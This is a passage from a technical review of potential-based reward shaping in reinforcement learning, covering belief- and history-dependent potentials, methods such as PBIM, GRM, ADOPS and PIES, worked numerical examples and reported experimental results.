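A convex potential does not always keep the shaped rewards convex, although Eck and colleagues also conclude in their two-page paper that it does. Convexity matters because many POMDP planners require the value of a belief to be convex, meaning that a mixture of two beliefs is never worth more than the average of their values. Araya, Buffet and colleagues (2010) proved in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* that convex rewards lead to convex values. But if the agent waits and observes nothing new, and the hidden state does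 not change, the shaping reward is −(1 − γ)Φ(b), which is concave when Φ is convex, and therefore not convex unless Φ is linear. A planner can avoid the problem by using Φ only as the value at the edge of its search, which produces the same plan as shaping.

### Beliefs about an unknown environment

The hidden information can also be the environment's transition probabilities. In Bayesian reinforcement learning, the agent starts with a belief b about these probabilities and updates it after every step. In *Reward Shaping for Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2015) let the potential depend on both the visible state s and the belief b.

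One of their potentials samples ten possible environments from the belief, solves each one and averages the optimal values of s, weighted by how likely each environment is. The other solves a single environment with the expected transition probabilities and a bonus for actions the agent has seldom tried. Both change as the agent learns, so the program stored the potential of each state-belief pair to keep it fixed. The researchers later stopped doing this because the planner also did well without it. The same pair came up again in fewer than 10% of lookups, which is plausible because every step adds an observation to the belief.

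The planner keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of each pair it might reach. It explores the action with the highest upper bound, and when time runs out it takes the action with the highest lower bound. Shaping lowers every value by Φ, so one way to adjust the bounds is to subtract Φ from both. Kim and colleagues prove that the planner then searches exactly as it would without shaping, because the bonus for reaching a pair cancels the reduction in its bounds.

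They therefore subtract only the smallest potential from the upper limits. Suppose two actions lead to pairs with the same upper limit but potentials of 5 and 2, and γ is 0.95. The first action's upper limit is then higher by 0.95 × 3 = 2.85, so the planner explores it first. They still subtract the full potential from the lower limits, so shaping changes which parts of the search tree the planner explores but not which action it picks from a given tree.

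With 0.1 seconds of computing time per step, the average total rewards were:

| Task | No shaping | Sampled environments | Optimistic environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of 5 states | 2,516 | 2,584 | 2,556 |
| 10 × 10 grid | 21.4 | 24.5 | 28.2 |
| Maze with 264 states | 772 | 786 | 937 |

The differences on the chain are within the margin of error, and the planner could find good actions there with a small search anyway. The gains in the larger tasks are clear, although the researchers chose the best of six bonus sizes for the optimistic potential. With an initial belief that suited these larger tasks better, shaping raised the grid score only from 33.9 to about 36 and the maze score only from 952 to at most 967.

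Lidayan and colleagues object that Kim and colleagues did not prove the shaping theorem for this setting, where rewards can change the agent's belief. The missing proof matters little for Kim and colleagues' planner, which knows the reward function and so learns nothing from the rewards. Lidayan and colleagues also prove the theorem for unknown rewards, with the shaping reward excluded from the agent's history.

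### When the belief is approximate

Exact beliefs usually take too much computation in large tasks, so many planners represent a belief by a small set of possible states, called particles. *Information Particle Filter Tree* (Fischer and Taş, 2020) used about 20 particles and a potential that estimates certainty from them.

Shaping terms can still cancel when the potential is only a rough estimate. During one simulated path, their planner uses the same particles when the agent arrives at a belief and when it leaves, so it adds and subtracts the same estimate. Drawing new particles in between would leave a remainder. If the estimated potential were 3.0 on arrival and 2.6 on departure, with γ = 0.95, the remainder would be 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38, as valued at the step of arrival. A consistently wrong belief, for instance from an agent that overestimates how well it hears, still gives a fixed potential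 for each history, so the shaping cancels, but it may guide the agent badly.

*Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (2025) describes a planner that keeps refining its beliefs while it searches. If such a planner used a potential defined on beliefs, each refinement would have to change both the bonus for reaching a belief and the deduction for leaving it.

Fischer and Taş compared the correct, discounted shaping reward with the plain gain in certainty, which does not match the planner's discount factor of 0.95. In their Light Dark task, the agent has to stop at a particular point on a line, but it can locate itself accurately only near a light elsewhere. In Laser Tag, it has to find and catch a moving target. The last column shows the planner they extended, which has no certainty reward:

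| Task | Discounted | Plain gain | No certainty reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light Dark, steps of up to 3 | 27.8 | 34.8 | 33.9 |
| Continuous Light Dark, steps of up to 3 | 32.3 | 35.9 | −19.6 |
| Continuous Light Dark, steps of up to 10 | 38.4 | 35.7 | −33.1 |
| Laser Tag | −8.9 | −9.0 | −12.0 |

Certainty rewards helped a great deal in the continuous tasks, where the agent first has to go to the light. The paper calls the difference between the two versions small, but in the first row it is 7 points, with standard errors below 1. In that row, the correct version did worse than no certainty reward, although exact planning would have given the same policy with or without the reward.

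With one second of planning per step, the agent did best when the certainty reward had a weight between about 60 and 120, and it earned less with larger weights. Four particles were enough, but more than 100 slowed the planner so much that its results got worse.

### Whether a smaller view makes shaping more useful

An agent that sees less has more to gain from a potential based on the full map, but its critic must also predict V − Φ from less information, which is harder. Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared views of 7 × 7 and 5 × 5 cells to test which effect is stronger.

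They predicted that shaping would help more with the smaller view. Their pre-registered measure was the number of steps a successful agent took from crossing the wall or lava line to reaching the goal. For each view, they calculated how much shaping changed this number, then subtracted the change at 7 × 7 from the change at 5 × 5. A negative result means that shaping saved more steps with the smaller view:

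| Task | Potential | Difference in steps | 98.75% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | Straight line | −2.2 | −5.5 to 0.9 |
| Wall | Shortest path | −1.7 | −7.4 to 3.1 |
| Lava | Straight line | −4.5 | −17.7 to 6.6 |
| Lava | Shortest path | +2.7 | −2.5 to 8.2 |

All four intervals include zero, so the study detected no change in the benefit of shaping. The change could still be large, because three of the four intervals include an extra saving of 5 steps, and the path after the line takes only 6 to 14 steps. The measure also starts after the agent has found the opening, so it excludes the part of the task where the shortest-path potential had helped most.

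The average success rate over training covers the whole task, but Khabibullaev and Dandekar report this comparison only as an estimate. On the lava task, the benefit of shaping hardly depended on the view. On the wall task, the effect of shaping on the success rate was lower with the smaller view, by 0.13 for the straight-line potential (interval 0.04 to 0.22) and by 0.28 for the shortest-path potential (0.01 to 0.57). This suggests that the added difficulty for the critic may outweigh the benefit of the extra information. But the shortest-path result depends heavily on the three runs in which the agent never learned. The other seven averaged about 0.93, almost the same as the unshaped agents' 0.94.

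## Potentials that depend on history or on learned quantities

A belief summarises what the agent has observed so far. Designers also base potentials on other facts about the past, such as which subgoals the agent has reached or how often it has visited a place. The state usually doesn't contain these facts, so the potential is no longer the fixed function of the state that the 1999 theorem requires.

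### Subgoals, task automata and novelty

Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, build a potential from subgoals that people name. They point out that this is often easier than demonstrating a whole task, because demonstrating a task on a robot takes skill in handling the robot, while naming subgoals only requires thinking of a few states on the way. Their potential is a constant times the number of subgoals the agent has reached. Because this number doesn't drop when the agent leaves a subgoal, the agent loses only a fraction 1 − γ of the potential on each later step, and the rest when the episode ends. If only the subgoal states had a high potential, the agent would lose the bonus as soon as it moved on.

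A task automaton, like the reward machine in the coffee example, records which stage of a task the agent has reached. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses automata to track safety rules and block actions that risk breaking them. One rule, for the video game Seaquest, requires a submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The automaton for this rule has 31 states because it has to count the steps since the pickup.

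Exploration bonuses reward the agent for visiting unfamiliar states. A simple bonus is a constant divided by the number of visits to the state. Random network distillation (RND) trains one neural network to predict the output of a second, fixed network with random weights, and uses the prediction error as the bonus. The error shrinks in states the agent has seen often, so the bonus depends on the entire training history. Programs usually add such bonuses directly to the task reward, which can change the best policy. In one well-known case, an agent with a bonus for unpredictable events kept watching a screen that showed random images.

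### What is needed besides cancellation

The shaping reward at step t is γΦ_(t+1) − Φ_t, where Φ_t is the potential at step t, whatever it depends on. If an episode ends after N steps with Φ_N = 0, the discounted sum of its shaping rewards is −Φ₀. This holds for any sequence of potentials, so shaping doesn't change how policies rank by expected return from the start, as long as no policy can influence Φ₀. In 2012, Devlin and Kudenko proved policy invariance for potentials that change over time, provided that the program uses the same value for a state's potential when the agent leaves the state as it did when the agent arrived.

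But most learners choose an action by comparing the rewards that follow it, not the return of the whole episode. From step t onward, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ_t, so Φ_t must not depend on the action the agent is about to choose.

In the running example, entering the goal from C is worth 10 and moving back to B is worth 8.1. Suppose the potential in C is 3 if the agent is about to enter the goal and 0 if it is about to move back. The shaped values are then 7 and 8.1, so the agent moves back. The shaping rewards still cancel over the episode, because an agent that enters the goal has already received an extra 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 on the step into C. But the learner credits that 2.7 to the decision to enter C rather than to the decision it makes there.

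A potential that depends only on the past avoids this problem but creates another for learners that store values by state. Suppose an agent can go straight from the start to a room X, or reach X through a checkpoint K. From X, the next step leads to a goal worth 10. The potential is 0 until the agent has passed K, 5 afterwards and 0 at the goal, and γ is 0.9. A learner that bootstraps arrives at these values for the two routes:

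| What the learner stores | Straight to X | Through K |
|---|---|---|
| Task values, no shaping | 9 | 8.1 |
| Shaped values for each position and whether the agent has passed K | 9 | 8.1 |
| Shaped values for each position, if the agent usually goes straight | 9 | 12.15 |
| Shaped values for each position, if it usually goes through K | 4.5 | 8.1 |

The correct shaped value of X is 10 before the checkpoint and 5 after it. A table with one entry for X stores an average of the two, so the route through K gets the full bonus but only part of the later deduction that should cancel it. The detour looks better whatever the mix of past visits, and more training does not correct this. A Monte Carlo learner would rank the routes correctly, because it adds up the actual rewards of each episode.

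Okudo and Yamada prove that shaping lowers each Q-value by the potential of the history, so one state can have several correct shaped values. Their pseudocode does not add the subgoal count to the learner's state, so the agent learns a single value in place of these. They still report faster learning than with the methods they compared against. The error matters less if the subgoals lie on the best route, as Okudo and Yamada intend, because the agent then gains nothing by avoiding the subgoals.

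#### The original task and the enlarged one

Bahrpeyma distinguishes potentials that a program revises during training from those that only appear to change. A potential that depends on the state of a reward machine, the current step of a plan or a belief is a fixed function if the task's state includes that information. The 1999 theorem then applies to the enlarged task, whose states combine the original state with the added information.

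Goodall and Belardinelli construct such a task by pairing every state of the environment with every state of the automaton. An action changes the environment's state as before, and the automaton's state changes by its own fixed rule. A policy that depends only on the current pair can then satisfy constraints that depend on the past, such as the time limit for surfacing.

Invariance in the enlarged task is guaranteed only for agents that can see the pair. In the checkpoint example, the best policy in the enlarged task goes straight to X, but an agent that sees only its position learns to take the detour. A network with memory may be able to reconstruct the missing part of the pair. Goodall and Belardinelli's experiments with neural networks rely on the model's memory of the episode instead of building the pairs.

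For novelty bonuses, the enlarged state would be impractically large because it would have to contain the visit count of every state or, for RND, the weights of the prediction network.

### Paying a bonus and taking it back

Forbes and colleagues derive a condition that covers potentials of any kind. From step t onward, shaping adds γ^(N−t) Φ_N − Φ_t to the return. The optimal policies stay the same if, at every step t, the expected value of this expression does not depend on the action the agent chooses at step t. When the final potential Φ_N is zero, the condition holds if Φ_t is fixed before the agent chooses. It also holds if both terms depend on the action but their effects cancel.

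They use this freedom to convert an existing bonus into exact shaping, a method they call potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM). The agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step. There it receives no new bonus and has to repay all the earlier ones, each divided by γ once for every step since it was paid. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent earns bonuses of 1, 0.5 and 1 in an episode of four steps:

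| Step | Owed before the step | Reward from PBIM | Discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 1.79 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 3.10 | −3.10 | −2.26 |

The last column adds up to zero. The amount owed is itself a potential. For example, the reward on step 2 is 0.9 × 1.79 − 1.11 = 0.5. The amount owed starts and ends at zero, so PBIM is ordinary shaping with a potential that depends on history. Forbes and colleagues use a different potential, based on the bonuses still to come, but it produces the same rewards.

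Their proof assumes that a bonus does not depend on actions the agent takes later. When the agent chooses an action on step 3, 1.79 in earlier bonuses remains to be subtracted, and nothing it does can change that amount. Visit counts and RND meet this assumption. Empowerment, a bonus for states from which the agent's actions can have many different effects, generally does not. The method also requires episodes to end, because otherwise the bonuses are never subtracted.

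Early in training, the large penalty on the last step can lead an agent to believe that states late in an episode are bad, although these are often the ones it needs to explore. Forbes and colleagues therefore also test a normalised version, which subtracts the running average bonus on every step before the last, so that the repayment on the last step averages about zero.

Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) lets the designer choose when to cancel each bonus. GRM must cancel the whole bonus exactly once, either in one step or in parts over several steps, and never before the agent receives it. Cancelling every bonus immediately leaves no shaping, and cancelling them all at the end of the episode makes GRM the same as PBIM. The designer can also cancel each bonus after a fixed delay, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. With a delay of one step, the potential is the latest bonus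 divided by γ.

Forbes and colleagues prefer some delay in subtracting the bonuses because the agent then takes longer to learn that collecting them gains it nothing, so they guide it for longer. But the delay also makes the correct values harder for the critic to learn. Two agents in the same state can have different amounts of past bonus still to be subtracted, and the correct shaped value is lower for the agent with more. A critic that cannot distinguish the two cases makes the same kind of error as the table in the checkpoint example.

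### Results on two small tasks

In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps to earn a reward of 1. Forbes and colleagues trained PPO agents with memory for 10 million steps. The bonus was α divided by the number of times the agent had visited the same position in the episode, with visits counted separately with and without the key.

Added directly, this bonus can make it worthwhile to stall. With γ = 0.995, waiting one step beside the goal costs the agent 0.005. With α = 0.025, a second step in the same square pays 0.025/2 = 0.0125, so the agent gains by waiting. In an easier setting, with α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, waiting costs 0.01 and pays only 0.0025. The table gives the training steps needed to converge, in millions, and the average episode length at the end of training:

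| Reward | Easier setting: training | Episode length | Harder setting: training | Episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2.95 | 35.9 | never | 634.8 |
| Plain bonus | 1.46 | 37.3 | 6.07 | 62.0 |
| PBIM | 2.29 | 37.1 | never | 634.7 |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.67 | 36.4 | 1.26 | 51.2 |
| GRM, delay of 1 | 5.39 | 36.2 | 5.86 | 35.7 |
| GRM, delay of 10 | 1.01 | 37.4 | 1.18 | 37.6 |

In the harder setting, the agent needed a bonus to learn at all, but after training with the plain bonus its episodes took 62 steps. With GRM and a ten-step delay, they took about 38 steps, and the agent learned five times as fast. The agent also learned quickly with normalised PBIM, but its episodes still took 51 steps, so it did not reach the optimal policy even though the conversion preserves that policy.

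Subtracting each bonus one step later was less reliable. The amount subtracted is slightly larger than the original bonus, so the net bonus is slightly negative in an area where every step gives about the same bonus. This discourages the agent from staying in unfamiliar areas. In a third setting, with α = 0.02 and γ = 0.995, the agent never learned unless the program also subtracted the average bonus.

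The significance tests compare the last 1,000 recorded points of each training run, so they do not measure how much the results would vary if the researchers retrained each agent.

In Cliff Walking, a tabular Q-learning agent walks along a cliff to a goal. It receives a reward of 100 for reaching the goal, −100 for falling off and −1 for any other step, and the best route takes 13 steps. The agent does not need a bonus here, so the experiment tested whether RND would distract it. Without a bonus, the agent took about 500 of the 5,000 episodes to find the best route. With plain RND, its rewards took about 4,000 episodes to reach the same level. With the normalised conversions, its rewards rose about as quickly as they did without a bonus.

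In final tests without random actions, however, only the agents with no bonus and those with a one-step delay took the best route in all ten runs. The others sometimes took longer. The agents' tables stored one value per position and action, with no record of bonuses still to be deducted, which may explain why the longer delays did worse.

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) had reported worse results for the same task in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, where agents with plain RND or unnormalised PBIM never learned to reach the goal. Training lasted 4,000 episodes, and the share of random actions took 2,250 episodes to fall to its minimum instead of 180. On a version with 50 columns, no agent learned a stable route in the first paper, but all of them came within about one step of the best average in the later paper, although both papers stated the same settings.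 These results are therefore weak evidence about which conversion works best.

### When repayment grows too large

Dividing by γ for every step of delay makes little difference in short episodes. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 grows to 1.1 after 10 steps, but to about 23,000 after 1,000.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* reports tests of PBIM in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent may play for a long time without scoring. Episodes could last 4,500 steps, and γ for the bonus was 0.99. PBIM's final penalties reached about 10¹⁹. The policy almost immediately settled on standing still with probability 1, and the agent never scored. The researchers trained only one agent with each version of PBIM, but the size of the penalty explains the failure.

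Shorter delays worked better, so they tested GRM with a delay of one step. It scored significantly lower than plain RND over ten runs per version, both with normalisation (p = 0.009) and without it (p = 0.031). The conversions preserved the optimal policies but removed much of the bonus's benefit.

The paper attributes this partly to a restriction in all potential-based methods. They make the expected sum of future shaping rewards independent of the current action, which is sufficient for policy invariance but not necessary. For example, a bonus equal to the task reward doubles every return and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. But the sum of these bonuses depends on the agent's actions, so no potential that meets the boundary condition can produce them.

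The alternative, ADOPS, leaves a bonus unchanged unless it would affect which actions look good. It uses separate critics for the task reward and the bonus. Suppose a state has a task value of 10 and a bonus value of 3, for a total of 13. An action with a task value of 8 is worse than the current policy on the task. If the action's bonus, including future bonuses, is worth 4, its total is 12 and ADOPS changes nothing. If the bonus is worth 6, the total is 14, and ADOPS lowers the reward by slightly more than 1 to bring the total below 13. It raises the reward when an action is at least as good as the policy on the task but its bonus is so small that its total falls below the state's.

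The proof requires accurate values and a learning algorithm that settles only on policies that no single change of action would clearly improve. It allows episodes that never end and bonuses that depend on later actions. Early in training, however, the critics have learned little about the task, so the corrections may be wrong. The researchers therefore tested a version that starts with the plain bonus and gradually introduces the corrections. Over 20 runs, this version performed best, scoring significantly higher than plain RND (p = 0.038).

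### The refuted conversion of advice

Another line of work starts from a person's advice, such as a reward of 1 for every move to the right. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed turning any such advice into a potential that the program learns during training. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, 2020) showed that the method can change the optimal policy.

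The method trains a second set of Q-values, using minus the advice as the reward. These values serve as the potential Φ(s, a), which depends on the action as well as the state. Once they have settled, they satisfy

Φ(s, a) = −advice + γ × (expected Φ of the next state and action).

The shaping reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) therefore equals the advice on average, so the agent receives the advice as a plain reward.

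According to the original proof, shaping lowers each Q-value by the initial potential, which is zero if the program starts Φ at zero. Behboudian and colleagues found that this is true only for the first action of the process. At step t, shaping lowers the Q-value by the current Φ_t(s, a), which differs between actions.

They demonstrated the error on a two-by-two grid with γ = 0.3, a goal worth 1 and bad advice that gave a reward of 1 for moving away from the goal. An agent beside the goal can enter it for a reward of 1. If it instead repeatedly follows the advice and returns, it earns 1 on every second step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.09) ≈ 1.10. Over 50 runs, the agents did not converge to the optimal policy, and more exploration did not help.

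Adding the current potential back to the Q-values before choosing an action restores the optimal policy. In the experiments, agents with this correction overcame bad advice, but with good advice they learned more slowly than agents without any advice. While an agent is still learning the potential, good advice keeps pushing the potential further below zero. The correction then adds a more negative number than the one used in the earlier shaping rewards, which makes the advised action look worse.

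### Fading the shaping out

Behboudian and colleagues propose a simpler method, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES). The agent learns its ordinary Q-values from the task reward alone and learns the value of the advice separately. When choosing an action, it adds the two, after multiplying the advice value by a weight that falls from 1 to 0 over a set number of episodes. After that, the advice has no influence, and the usual convergence results for the learner apply.

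PIES sped up learning with good advice on a 20-by-20 grid and in a pole-balancing task, and agents recovered from bad advice on the small grid. But the researchers chose the length of the fade to suit the advice, using 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good advice. A designer who does not know how good the advice is cannot do this.

The guarantee also concerns what happens after the advice has faded, so it helps little if training ends soon afterwards. By then the agent has learned from behaviour that the advice influenced. With SARSA, which Behboudian and colleagues used, even the task's Q-values reflect that behaviour, because SARSA learns the value of the actions the agent actually takes. The agent needs time to correct those values.

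A program can also add a bonus to the reward and gradually reduce the bonus's weight to zero. If training stops before then, the remaining bonus may still affect the agent's behavior. In the harder DoorKey setting, waiting one step beside the goal earns a bonus of 0.0125 at full weight and loses 0.005, so this incentive to stall disappears once the weight is below 0.4. A loop that the agent can repeat without losing reward would remain attractive until the weight was much smaller.

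Fading a bonus can also remove help that the agent still needs. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* tested PIES in Montezuma's Revenge by fading the RND bonus to zero over the first half of training. The agents did well at first, but their scores fell rapidly as the bonus approached zero. Scores did not recover in the second half, when the agents trained on the task reward alone and the optimal policies were therefore those of the original task.
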